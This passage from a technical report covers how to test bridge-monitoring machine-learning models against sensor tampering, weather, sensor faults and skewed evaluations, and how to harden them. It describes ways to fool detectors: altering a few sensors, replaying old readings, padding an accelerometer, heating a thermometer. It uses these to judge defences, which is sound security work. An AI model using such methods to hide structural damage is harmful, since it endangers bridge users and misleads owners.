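Adaptation matters because a protection that stops earlier alterations may do nothing against new ones. The WADI tester with a copy of the detector stopped searching as soon as the reconstruction error fell just below the threshold. If the supplier then lowered the threshold a little, the detector would catch those readings, but in a new search the tester would aim for the lower threshold. The apparent improvement might therefore disappear in a second test.

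Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues built this idea into their measure of a protection. Their detector checks whether the counts obey a conservation law, since people don't appear or vanish at street junctions. They let a fully informed tester attack the system with the check and without it, then calculated

margin = 1 − (worst damage found with the check) / (worst damage found without it)

Damage here means the error in the estimated flow of people through the streets. The margin was 0.54 when the tester controlled one counter and 0.19 when they controlled a third of the counters. So the physical law restricted the attacker, in line with the WADI results, but much less once many sensors were compromised.

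The last step is to plot recall against the number of sensors an attacker controls, because attackers differ in how many they can reach. Someone with a ladder may reach one accelerometer, while someone with a key may reach all of them. Each point should show the lowest recall that any tester achieved with that many sensors or fewer. The WADI tester without a copy of the detector got recall down to 0.27 with four sensors but only to 0.45 with 30. Since someone who controls 30 sensors can leave 26 of them alone, the value plotted for 30 should be no higher than 0.27. Even this curve may overstate the model's robustness, since a more skilled tester might lower recall further.

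The owner should also ask for a separate curve for each type of damage. On the hydraulic rig, one pair of temperature and vibration sensors had a Γ about 450 times lower for the accumulator than for the cooler. Averaging the two would have hidden the accumulator's low Γ.

### Beyond the water testbed

Later work on water plants mostly confirms that altering a few sensors can be enough, but it doesn't show that 5% is always enough. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial intrusion detection, reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on the SWaT water-treatment testbed by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, about a quarter. It also notes that both Zizzo's group and Erba and colleagues changed the values of readings but not their timing. A test that copies their design therefore doesn't cover late or out-of-order readings.

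The damage also depends on the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) simulated a chlorination process and attacked three types of classifier. Accuracy fell significantly, but the size of the drop varied with the classifier and the attack. A supplier therefore can't rely on test results from another company's product or from its own previous model. Ozbek and colleagues, reviewing several evasion studies, conclude that a strong score on clean data is no evidence of robustness to attack.

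Models that monitor jet engines show a similar weakness. In *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, Zhou, Canady and colleagues used simulated engine data to train neural networks that estimate how close an engine is to failure. One network predicted whether an engine had 15 or fewer cycles left, and was right 94.6% of the time on clean data. When a fully informed tester could change each reading by up to 2% of its range, accuracy fell to 55.9%. When the limit was 10%, accuracy fell to 2.2%.

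Another network predicted how many cycles an engine had left, with an average error of 13.4 cycles on clean data. Changing the sensor readings by 2% raised the error to 45.9 cycles when the tester tried to make the predictions too high, and to 34.2 when the tester tried to make them too low. Overestimates were therefore easier to cause, and they are the dangerous errors because they make a worn engine appear to have plenty of life left.

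The engine study supports the view that small, well-chosen changes to sensor readings can make an accurate monitor fail outside the water industry too. It doesn't show how many sensors an attacker needs, because the tester could alter all 21. The tester also limited the size of each change but didn't check that the altered temperatures, pressures and speeds were physically consistent with one another, so some of the failures might depend on readings that no engine would produce. None of these studies tested a monitor on a bridge.

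### How a test can mislead

The most common way to get a good result is to use a weak tester. The detector on the hydraulic rig caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But the researchers also examined groups of one to four channels, each paired with one of the four condition estimates, and found a blind spot in 64.7% of the pairs. A blind spot means that some small, coordinated change would shift the estimate while leaving the detector's evidence almost unchanged.

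The detector reduced 85 features to eight numbers. A tester with access to four channels can adjust the scale and shift of each, and some combinations of these eight adjustments hardly change the eight numbers. These blind spots don't always lead to a successful attack, because the required change may be too large. Still, in a separate comparison on one- and two-channel groups, random alterations set off the alarm in 95.9% of cases, while alterations designed to produce a false healthy verdict set it off in only 49.2%.

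A report with this fault usually describes the alterations as "noise" or "random perturbations". It may omit how many attempts the tester made, or whether the tester was trying to hide damage or to cause any error. An owner can ask for both details, and should treat a test that used only random changes as a test of sensor faults.

Altered readings that no sensor could produce make a model look worse than it is. They are easy to miss if the report gives the size of each change only in normalised units, such as "0.05", and never shows an altered record. The owner should ask for a few altered files in the logger's own format. If the supplier's ordinary software can't turn those files into the features used in the test, the tester probably used impossible readings.

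Averages can be just as misleading. Suppose a model keeps a recall of 0.95 when the tester alters any one of 11 accelerometers, but only 0.05 when they alter the twelfth. The average is 0.875, but an informed attacker will target the twelfth. Of the 680 cases that Chebolu and colleagues kept for comparing their rankings, 94 were real failures, so a tester could truthfully report that the system withstood 86% of the cases. It is a warning sign if a report gives a mean without the minimum or doesn't list the sensor groups tested.

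The hardest fault to spot is a defence that only hides the gradient, which many testers use to choose how to change the input. For example, a supplier might round each natural frequency to the nearest 0.1 before the model uses it. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a search that relies on it gets stuck. But a change from 2.04 to 2.06 still moves the rounded value from 2.0 to 2.1, and the label may flip as it did before the rounding was added.

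Random steps in a defence can cause the same problem. Zhou and colleagues protected their engine model by blanking out some of the readings at random, rebuilding them and combining ten predictions. With a basic blanking rate of 40%, adjusted for how closely the sensors were related, accuracy under the 10% alterations rose from 2.2% to 41.9%, but accuracy on clean data fell from 94.6% to 88.2%. The improvement may be real, but the paper doesn't describe a test that accounted for the randomness, for example by looking for alterations that work across many random draws. Until someone runs such a test, 41.9% is best read as an upper limit.

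Test results can show that a search for attacks got stuck. A tester who knows more can always use a less informed tester's attack, so if extra knowledge leads to a weaker attack, the search was incomplete. This happened even in the founding study. On the simulated network, replaying all 43 sensors reduced recall to 0, while the tester with a copy of the detector reduced it only to 0.14, which clearly wasn't the worst case. The search had a limited number of attempts and didn't use gradients, so hidden gradients weren't the cause.

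The owner can also check the end of the curve, where the tester controls every sensor and may send any plausible record. The tester can then replay a recording from before the bridge was damaged, and a model that receives only those readings can't detect the damage. Its recall should therefore be close to its false-alarm rate, perhaps 1%. If the report still shows 90% recall, the tester probably didn't try replay, or the system uses information the tester couldn't alter, which the supplier should be able to identify.

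## Testing against weather, sensor faults and change over time

Even if nobody ever tampers with the bridge's readings, the weather will change them every day, because it alters the stiffness and mass that set the natural frequencies. For small changes, all in per cent,

change in frequency ≈ ½ × (change in stiffness − change in mass)

Heat softens asphalt and concrete, which lowers a bridge's natural frequencies. Vehicles also lower them by adding mass. *Structural Health Monitoring in Composite Structures*, a review, cites a 46-metre girder bridge whose natural frequencies fell by 5.4% under heavy traffic, about as much as if it had lost a tenth of its stiffness. Rain that soaks into a deck adds mass too, and 2% more mass would lower the frequencies by about 1%. If the water then freezes, the frequencies rise. Pivetta, Pellegrino and Zanini (2026) explain in *A new frequency-geometry-temperature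 equation tool for existing PRC bridges* that ice in the pores of the concrete and asphalt stiffens the whole structure.

An early crack changes a bridge's natural frequency much less than temperature does, because the crack weakens only a short length of the deck while the frequency depends on the whole span. *Modal strain monitoring of a post-tensioned concrete girder bridge* (Van De Velde, 2025) describes natural frequencies as sensitive to temperature but not very sensitive to local changes in stiffness.

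In *Some conclusions from the measurements of temperatures and their gradients*, Mahowald, Maas and colleagues describe a bridge in Luxembourg with very thick asphalt, which they call perhaps an extreme case. Its first natural frequency falls by about 0.7% for each degree the concrete warms. A change of 20 degrees therefore shifts it by about 14%, more than the roughly 10% fall that severe damage to a concrete bridge typically causes. The steel and the concrete also warm at different rates, and the resulting temperature difference shifts the frequency by another 5% or so, so readings from a single thermometer aren't enough to fully correct for the weather.

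### The Z24 bridge

The best-known measurements of weather and damage on the same bridge come from the Z24, a concrete overpass above the Swiss motorway between Bern and Zurich. Engineers monitored it for almost a year, then damaged it in stages before its demolition in 1998. *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (Brincker, Andersen and Zhang, 2002) reports its natural frequencies after each stage, and *Unsupervised Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Bridge Structural Health Monitoring* (Abraham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives their range while the bridge was undamaged.

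| State of the bridge | First frequency (Hz) | Change | Second frequency (Hz) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before damage | 3.88 | | 5.02 | |
| Pier lowered 20 mm | 3.87 | −0.3% | 5.06 | +0.8% |
| Pier lowered 40 mm | 3.86 | −0.5% | 4.93 | −1.8% |
| Pier lowered 80 mm | 3.76 | −3.1% | 5.00 | −0.4% |
| Pier lowered 95 mm | 3.69 | −4.9% | 4.92 | −2.0% |
| Foundation tilted | 3.84 | −1.0% | 4.65 | −7.4% |
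| After the last tendon ruptures | 3.83 | −1.3% | 4.72 | −6.0% |
| Undamaged, during monitoring | 3.81 to 4.38 | 14% range | 4.98 to 5.89 | 18% range |

Freezing probably causes most of the undamaged range. Above 0 °C, according to Mahowald and colleagues, the first frequency changes by only about 0.1% per degree, with a scatter of about 2.5%. Air temperatures reached 36 °C, so warm weather and scatter together explain about 6 percentage points of the 14-point range. Frost would account for most of the other 8, a larger change than any of the damage caused in this frequency. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the temperature effect on the Z24 at about 30%, against 7% for damage. The 30% is hard to reconcile with the ranges in the table, but weather has the larger effect on either figure.

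Frost also raises the frequency, while damage lowers it. If the deck were frozen, with a first frequency of 4.38 Hz, and then suffered the worst of the pier damage, that frequency would fall to about 4.17 Hz, still well above the reference value. A model that flagged only low frequencies would miss the damage until the thaw.

Frequency monitoring can miss damage to the tendons, the steel cables that hold the concrete in compression. Between the last stage before the tendon ruptures and the end of the tests, the first frequency moved from 3.84 to 3.83 Hz and the second from 4.69 to 4.72 Hz. Brincker and colleagues point out that vibration properties depend directly on stiffness and not on strength. A bridge can therefore lose much of its strength while its frequencies hardly change, and correcting for temperature will not reveal the loss.

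### How random test sets flatter a model

Developers often test a model on a randomly chosen fifth of their data. With monitoring data, this test is far too easy because near-identical readings end up in both the training and test sets, as may have happened with the halved Los Alamos recordings.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in bearings, the rolling parts that support a motor's shaft. Earlier studies had found that accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60% when the test used bearings absent from training. Those studies had also trained on fewer bearings, which could explain part of the fall, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. In a simulated example, the highest accuracy possible from the genuine signs of a fault was 90.3%. Models tested on bearings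 used in training scored higher because they had learned to identify each bearing and match it to its label. Testing on familiar bearings also ranked two models in the wrong order when training included four or more bearings, so a buyer relying on that test would have chosen the worse model.

Studies still commonly split their data in ways that can put the same bearing in both the training and test sets. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one didn't describe its split.

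The inflation doesn't always show in the overall score. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a paper on network attacks, found that one model's recall was 93.65% on a random split but 79.65% on recordings left out of its training data. Its F1 score was about 88% in both tests because the random split also produced more false alarms.

### Holding out a winter, a sensor, a type of damage and a bridge

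The owner wants to know how the model will perform next year, so the tester has to withhold whole periods of data from training. To test the effect of weather, the tester trains the model without one season and then runs it on that season. If that season is winter, a burst of alarms in the first frost would show that the model mistakes cold for damage. To check whether weather hides damage from the model, the tester can lower the frequencies measured in the withheld winter by, say, 5% and see whether the model raises an alarm. This test is crude because real damage changes each frequency by a different amount, but a model that fails it is unlikely to detect a real crack.

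A model may face colder weather in service than in training, even if its supplier waits to train it on a winter's data. Many monitored bridges also don't have a full winter on record. Of the 30 Italian bridges that Pivetta and colleagues studied, about a third had under 90 days of data, and only a few had any data from below 0 °C.

Published results can appear to test a model on unfamiliar cold weather when they don't. *Novel Anomaly Detection for Robust Dynamic Monitoring of Bridges under Freezing Impacts*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, reports one false alarm in 695 undamaged test readings from the Z24 bridge and no misses in 457 damaged ones. The model was trained on the first 2,780 readings in order, which is better than a random split. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) places the bridge's most noticeable cold spell at roughly readings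 1,200 to 1,500. If the two papers number the readings alike, the training data included that cold spell.

The second bridge, the KW51 railway bridge in Belgium, has a similar limitation. The undamaged test readings are the last 269 before strengthening work began in May, so they probably cover about three weeks of spring. One false alarm in 269 readings is a rate of 0.37%. The paper's figure of 0.037% seems to include the training readings as well.

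Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their 96 recordings from the Z24 bridge came from a short period of mild weather, so their false-alarm rate of about 4% doesn't cover frost.

*Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) reports that seasonal expansion of the deck made one mode of vibration disappear, rather than just shifting its peak. A model that expects a fixed list of peaks might then mistake a neighbouring peak for the missing one. Bridges also change slowly without being damaged. *Some remarks on the influence of temperature-variations, non-linearities, repeatability and ageing* (2015) lists creep and shrinkage of concrete and the ageing of rubber bearing pads among the causes. An owner with several years of data should therefore also withhold the latest year for testing.

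Sensor faults need their own test because they are routine. Some of the 16 accelerometers on the Z24 bridge failed in service, and the system on the Luxembourg bridge broke down in April and November 2008 and recorded very little in 2009. Abraham and colleagues used only recordings that were complete on all eight chosen channels, so their results don't show what would happen if a sensor failed.

The tester should run the model with each sensor in turn disconnected, then stuck at one value, then drifting. If the model still outputs "undamaged" after losing the only accelerometer near a pier, the owner needs a rule that replaces that output with "no result". An accelerometer that drifts until it reads 10% too high makes a peak taller but does not change its frequency. A logger clock that runs 1% fast or slow shifts every frequency by about 1%.

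A drifting thermometer could be worse. On the Luxembourg bridge, a reading 5 °C too high would lower the expected frequency by 0.16 Hz, or about 3.5%, so a real fall of that size would look normal.

A model may also have learned to detect only the kinds of damage in its training data. To check, the tester can train it on pier settlement and test it on tendon ruptures, then swap them. Even a model trained only on normal data needs this check, because its developers may have chosen its features or threshold with certain damage in mind. Abraham and colleagues included about 5% of the damaged recordings, or two or three of 48, in the training data for their combined model. They did this as an experiment and say it generally isn't feasible in practice, so the model's recall of 0.88 isn't a reliable measure of how well it detects unfamiliar damage.

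If the supplier trained the model on other bridges, the most important test is on a bridge that was not in the training data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide based mainly on medical research, states that nobody can claim a model works at a new site without withholding whole sites from training. Three sites allow only three such experiments. Testing on data from a later period is not a substitute, because the same equipment can appear in both the training and test data. In a hard-drive data set in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), 95% of the drives had records both before and after the date used to split the data.

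### The false alarms in a year

The Los Alamos classifier's two false alarms in about 260 undamaged examples are a rate of 0.77%. With one reading an hour, that gives

0.0077 × 8,760 hours ≈ 67 false alarms a year

With only two events to base the rate on, the true figure could plausibly be from about 12 to 210. The frame also stood in a laboratory, where it was not exposed to frost or lorries. If a serious crack starts once in 50 years, as assumed earlier, the owner would deal with over 3,000 false alarms for each real crack.

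The owner could raise the alarm threshold, but the model would then miss more damage. The Luxembourg measurements allow a rough estimate of how much more. The first frequency is about 4.5 Hz, and readings scatter around the value expected for the temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.10 Hz. The estimate assumes that the scatter follows a normal distribution and that the alarm sounds when a reading is too far below the expected value.

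| Alarm threshold (Hz below expected) | False alarms a year | Chance of missing a 5% fall | Chance of missing a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 199 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.242 | 67 | 57% | 2% |
| 0.300 | 12 | 77% | 7% |
| 0.350 | 2 | 89% | 16% |

These chances of missing damage apply to a single reading. Taking more readings helps if the scatter changes from hour to hour, but much of it comes from weather that lasts for days. The owner can reduce false alarms and missed damage at the same time only by reducing the scatter. Mahowald and colleagues reduced it to 0.076 Hz by using only periods of steady temperature between 0 and 15 °C. At the false-alarm rate in the third row, this would cut the chance of missing a 5% fall from 77% to about 52%, but the model would give no result in frost or on hot, sunny days.

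An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, so the chance that damage gets attention is

recall × share of alarms that people follow up

If a model has a recall of 95% but the crew has learned to check only one alarm in five, the crew will respond to only 19% of real damage. Champneys and colleagues feared this loss of confidence in the alarms, which may not show up in any record. After a January with many false alarms, a technician might raise the threshold from 0.242 to 0.350 Hz. This would stop almost all the false alarms, but it would also raise the chance of missing a 5% fall from 57% to 89%. Before installation, the owner should decide how many false alarms a year the crew can investigate, then check how much damage the model misses at the threshold that keeps false alarms to that number.

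### Why nobody can draw the curve for a bridge

A probability-of-detection curve shows the chance that a method detects damage of each size. If Δ is the fall in frequency that the damage causes, t the alarm threshold and σ the scatter, then under the same assumptions as before

probability of detection = Φ((Δ − t) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With a threshold of 0.30 Hz, the model detects a 5% fall 23% of the time and a 10% fall 93% of the time. It reaches 90% at a fall of about 9.5%, which is nearly severe damage.

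The owner needs the curve in millimetres of crack length, so someone has to measure how much cracks of different lengths lower the frequency. Tests on the Z24 bridge give four points for pier settlement, with almost no effect at 20 and 40 mm and a clear effect at 80 and 95 mm. Those points come from one pier on one bridge, so they don't show how much the effect varies between bridges. The 457 readings taken after damage don't add more cases of damage.

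By the same calculation as for the safety integrity levels, a tester needs 29 independent cases without a miss to show 90% detection of one size of damage. Testing five sizes of each of three types of damage would take 435 damaged bridges. Fitting a smooth curve through all the sizes would reduce that number, but the test would still need more damaged bridges than anybody could afford. People who qualify inspection methods for small metal parts don't have this problem, because they can make more cracked samples.

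### Borrowed damage

Testers can simulate as much structural damage as they need. *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning* (2024) used a computer model of the KW51 bridge to calculate how its vibration frequencies would change if different parts failed. However, the readings labelled "intact" came almost entirely from the real bridge, where environmental noise caused errors of up to 6.7%. A classifier trained on such data could score well partly by distinguishing simulated readings from measured ones.

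Impraimakis and Palkanoglou (2025), in *A generative adversarial network optimization method for damage detection and digital twinning*, instead trained a neural network to generate artificial vibration records resembling those from the Z24 bridge in different states. These look more realistic than calculated frequencies, but the network needed records of the damaged bridge to imitate, and an owner whose bridge has never been damaged has no comparable records.

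The other approach is to transfer what a model has learned on one structure to another. Most of the work that Zhang and Liang review does this with domain adaptation, which adjusts the features until data from the two structures overlap. Some methods directly minimise a measure of the distance between the two sets of data. Others train a second network to identify which structure a reading came from, and adjust the features until it can no longer do so reliably.

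The overlap can be misleading. Suppose the source bridge has both damaged and undamaged readings, but the owner's bridge has only undamaged ones. Forcing the two sets to match could push some of the owner's undamaged readings into the damaged region, or blur the difference between damaged and undamaged readings that the model needs. Zhang and Liang conclude that domain adaptation has improved generalisation significantly, but find that studies often neglect uncertainty and use data and test methods too varied to compare easily.

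Even predicting a healthy bridge's frequency from other bridges is difficult. Pivetta and colleagues fitted a formula to their 30 bridges, all of the same basic type, and tried it on another bridge. The predicted frequency was off by about 15%, which is more than severe damage would typically change it. The error was nearly the same in all three readings they checked. A short calibration on the bridge itself would therefore probably remove most of it, but calibrating for damage in the same way would require damaging the bridge.

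More encouragingly, Vieira and colleagues found that the number of different bearings in training was decisive for performance on new ones. This suggests that suppliers should collect damage data from many bridges rather than more readings from a few. For now, damage data from simulations or other structures is better for rejecting a model than for approving one. An owner can reject a model that misses a large simulated crack in perfect weather without waiting for a real crack to test it on.

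### From ordinary faults to attacks

A model that copes with frost and failing sensors may still be easy for an attacker to fool. If a model adds up n inputs with equal weights and each input has a random error of size ε, the errors partly cancel and the total typically moves in proportion to ε√n. An attacker who pushes every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the total in proportion to εn. That is √n times as far, or about 9 times for 82 sensors and 32 times for a curve with 1,000 points. Real models are more complicated, but the hydraulic rig showed the same kind of gap between random and designed alterations.

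A model that fails the ordinary test will also fail against anyone who can reach a sensor, because that person can disconnect it or make it drift. On the Luxembourg bridge, a heating pad taped to the thermometer could hide a 3.5% fall in frequency, just as a faulty thermometer would. The ordinary tests also cost less, which is another reason to run them first and pay for an attack test only if the model passes.

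## Protecting the model and the system around it

An owner whose model fails an attack test can harden the model, add protections that don't depend on it, or keep more of the inspections. Hardening seems cheapest because it changes only software. But it helps least against most of the attackers in the bridge's threat model, who are more likely to replay old files than compute an adversarial example.

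### Training on altered readings

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. For each genuine reading x with label y, the developer searches for the altered version x′, within a size limit ε, that the current model gets most wrong. The developer then adjusts the model to label x′ correctly, and repeats the process as the model changes. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

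sum over all readings of [ largest loss(M(x′), y) for any x′ within ε of x ]

Here the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is.

Yang, Deng and colleagues tried this in *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024), using the Los Alamos frame and a 1:20 scale model of a three-span bridge. They added a second term, circle loss, which pulls examples of the same state together inside the network and pushes different states apart, so that fewer examples lie near a boundary between labels. For the frame, they let the attacker change each of 1,640 values by at most 0.1. The table gives the percentage of correct labels when the attacker knew everything about the model.

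| Protection | Unaltered | Repeated gradient steps | Optimisation search | Alteration network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 41.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | 99.5 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 98.5 | 69.5 | 25.2 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial training with circle loss | 95.9 | 76.5 | 55.5 | 84.3 |

The improvement is large, but an attacker using the optimisation search still fools the best version nearly half the time. That version's accuracy under gradient steps also drops from 76.5% to 54.4% when the limit on the attacker's changes rises from 0.1 to 0.15, so the protection depends on the developer correctly guessing how large those changes will be.

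Circle loss mattered less on the scale bridge. The full method raised accuracy under gradient steps from 26.8% to 81.1%, but the same mixture of adversarial examples without circle loss raised it to 78.3%. Against the optimisation search, the full method's accuracy was only 25.2%.

These are early results from two laboratory structures. Each example from the scale bridge contains 20 readings per sensor, taken over about 2.4 milliseconds, so neighbouring examples could easily have been split between the training and validation data. The scores also count every wrong label equally, so an owner can't tell from them how often a damaged state was labelled undamaged.

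Hardening lowered ordinary accuracy on the frame by 3.7 percentage points. At one reading an hour, errors would rise from about 35 to 360 a year, though some would only confuse one kind of damage with another. Raff and colleagues' break-even formula assumed that a hardened model does as well under attack as it does normally, which is far too generous here. If hardening prevents errors on 55.5% of manipulated readings, and an attack-induced error does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary one, hardening breaks even when an attacker manipulates about one reading in 15,000. For a bridge monitored every ten minutes, that is one manipulated reading every three and a half months.

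The money spent on hardening can benefit the owner even without an attack. With heavy random noise on the frame's data, the hardened model scored 92.8% and the ordinary one 84.8%. With lighter noise, the ordinary model still scored higher.

Newer work from other fields suggests that the benefit depends on the detector. *ROAST* (2026) trained anomaly detectors on patients whose data were hardest to manipulate. Under a simple gradient attack, average recall rose by 9.9% for a nearest-neighbour detector and 1.9% for a one-class SVM, but did not change for a neural network. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) had more success with a separate network that rejects manipulated inputs before they reach the main model, cutting the share of successful attacks to between 5% and 8%. A bridge with ten minutes between readings has plenty of time to run this second network, although Yang and colleagues had dismissed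 the approach for structures because of the extra computing. The harder problem is that an attacker who knows about the second network can try to fool both.

### A guarantee with a radius

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody tried. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) present a method whose robustness to small changes can be proved. It makes many copies of a reading, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every copy, runs them all through the model and returns the most common label. A small change to the reading shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and the vote can't change much.

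Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can then alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature.

With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

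R = 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32

An attacker could apply the whole 0.32 to one feature. If the attacker instead spread it evenly over the 1,640 values of a Los Alamos example, each value would change by 0.32/√1,640, or about 0.008 standard deviations, assuming each has been standardised to a standard deviation of 1.

The attack in the table could change every value by 0.1, for a total change of 0.1 × √1,640 ≈ 4.05. That is about 13 times the certified radius if the scales are comparable. Yang and colleagues' smoothed model used noise of only 0.1, which would give a radius of 0.13 with the same probabilities. It is therefore unsurprising that smoothing didn't protect the model from the optimisation search.

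Adding more noise gives a larger radius but blurs the readings. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on photographs, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. To cover the attack on the frame at a probability of 0.9, the noise would have to be about 3.2, or three times each feature's normal spread. A vibration curve might tolerate more noise than expected if many of its points carry the same information, as in high-resolution images, but this needs testing.

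The software can only estimate the probabilities, so computing time also limits the radius. If all n noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. With noise of 0.25, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.38, and 100,000 copies at most about 0.95, so a thousand times the computation increases the maximum radius about two and a half times.

*RRISE* (2026) describes this computation as an obstacle to real-time use and proposes a second model that estimates the radius in one step. The bridge owner may not need it. Farjad and colleagues ran a fairly large crack-photo classifier on a Raspberry Pi, the kind of cheap computer they used on the Memorial Bridge, and it took about 68 seconds to process 100 images. At that speed, the computer could easily process a hundred noisy copies between readings, but a thousand would take over 11 minutes, slightly too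 long to finish before the next reading.

Certificates also give conservative estimates of robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared them with real attacks at a noise level of 0.25. In every comparison, the smoothed model was more robust than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. However, the attacks were generated using a substitute model, and a better-informed attacker might have narrowed the gap.

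### Changes that the certificate doesn't cover

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If the model misses a crack in unaltered readings, smoothing can still certify "undamaged" with a large radius. The guarantee also doesn't cover an altered model file or the replay of old readings, such as last spring's vibrations, which differ from today's by far more than 0.32.

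The guarantee also applies only to the numbers that received the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that certificates for a raw waveform, a spectrum and a network's internal features can all be valid without being comparable. An owner can't tell from a radius of 0.32 on a frequency response function how far somebody could move an accelerometer. To find that out, the owner needs a certificate for the raw record or an attack test that starts from it.

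Timing errors are another gap. If a clock error shifts a vibration record by a few readings, an engineer would regard it as the same record, but comparing the two versions point by point can show a large difference. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying anomaly detectors against such changes. It uses dynamic time warping, a distance that allows the time axis to stretch before comparing values. Under attacks designed around that distance, the method improved F1 by up to 18.7% over ordinary smoothing.

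It may not suit vibration. The new certificate is zero unless the ordinary radius exceeds a quantity that depends on how much the signal varies within a short window:

√(sum over all points of (largest difference from a nearby point)²)

For a record of 1,640 points that each differ from a neighbour by 0.01 standard deviations, this quantity is 0.40, so a radius of 0.32 would give no protection against time shifts. Neighbouring points in real vibration records differ by much more than 0.01 standard deviations. The method looks more promising for slow signals such as tank levels.

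### Protections outside the model

The limits of hardening matter less if something else can reveal the damage. The table gives a rough judgement of what four measures would do if somebody were hiding a serious crack in the invented bridge.

| Measure | Rubber pad under one accelerometer | Old files replayed at the logger | Altered model sent as an update | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sensor readings | No help | Exposes it, if readings are numbered | No help | New sensor hardware, key management |
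| Physical check between sensors | Often exposes it | No help, since old files agree | Helps if it runs on another computer | More false alarms |
| Fixed alarm on a separate displacement gauge | Helps if the deck has moved | Helps if the deck has moved | Helps if the deck has moved | A second logger, power supply and modem |
| Inspection on the old timetable | Helps at the next visit | Helps at the next visit | Helps at the next visit | The savings the owner wanted |

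Authentication lets a computer check that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody has changed it since. It works like the signatures on training data, but it has to start as close to the sensor as possible. If the logger signs the readings, someone who feeds it false signals gets valid signatures on them. Each reading also needs a unique number or timestamp, because otherwise someone could replay an old reading and its signature would still be valid.

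The reference architecture that Farjad and colleagues published in 2025 places authentication or encryption at the nodes that power the sensors. It also calls for one-way transfers and file integrity checks between the logger and the small computer that runs the model. Their installation on the Memorial Bridge falls short of this design because its logger sends files unencrypted.

Farjad and colleagues measured the crack-photo classifier's processor and memory use. On the Raspberry Pi it used about 30% of the processor above idle and 548 MB of memory, against 53% and 691 MB on a rival board with fewer processor cores. It ran at nearly the same speed on both. A nearest-neighbour model, which has to store its training data, wouldn't run on the rival board until they cut the data from 40,000 images to 5,000. These figures show that a cheap computer can run a modest model with capacity to spare.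 They don't include the load from authentication or encryption, which the researchers didn't measure separately.

Even perfect authentication can't establish whether a reading is true. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives the example of a phone that accurately reports a poor signal its owner deliberately caused. Likewise, the accelerometer on a rubber pad correctly signs its record of the wrong vibrations.

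Physical checks can help detect a muffled accelerometer, because its readings no longer match those of its neighbours. But every check has to allow for noise, and an attacker can keep changes within that allowance. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that three of the 15 attacks in the WADI water data are smaller than one standard deviation of normal noise, which limits any detector trained only on normal data. In the same study, a simple PCA detector had a precision of 0.852 but a recall of only 0.528, because it missed attacks that built up gradually.

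A fixed alarm needs no training. A structural engineer calculates how far a pier can safely settle, and a gauge raises the alarm at some fraction of that distance. The gauge will miss small cracks, but it measures settlement, which the vibration model is bad at detecting. Lowering a pier of the Z24 bridge by 20 mm barely changed the bridge's vibration frequencies, but a displacement gauge would have measured the movement directly.

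### Two monitors behind one gateway

Owners often hope to make up for a mediocre monitor by buying a second one. If two monitors each miss damage once in 100 demands and fail independently, both miss it only once in 10,000 demands.

That calculation breaks down if both monitors get their readings through the same gateway. Let p be the chance that each monitor misses damage by itself, and c the chance that the gateway is feeding both of them false readings when the damage appears. Then

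chance that both miss = c + (1 − c) · p²

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the result is 0.0011, or about once in 900 demands. A third monitor would improve this only to about once in 1,000, because the gateway causes nearly all the failures. If an attacker already controls the gateway, c is 1 and adding monitors behind it will not help.

A second gateway isn't enough if the monitors are alike. Yang and colleagues made adversarial examples for their ordinary model of the frame, then tested them on another model trained by a different method. The second model's accuracy fell from 98.3% on unaltered data to 42.4% on these examples. Examples made for the second model reduced the first model's accuracy to 24.7%. The adversarially trained models remained between 71% and 82% accurate. Ordinary conditions can also make similar models fail together. For example, two models that have never been trained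 on data from a frost will probably both be wrong during the first one.

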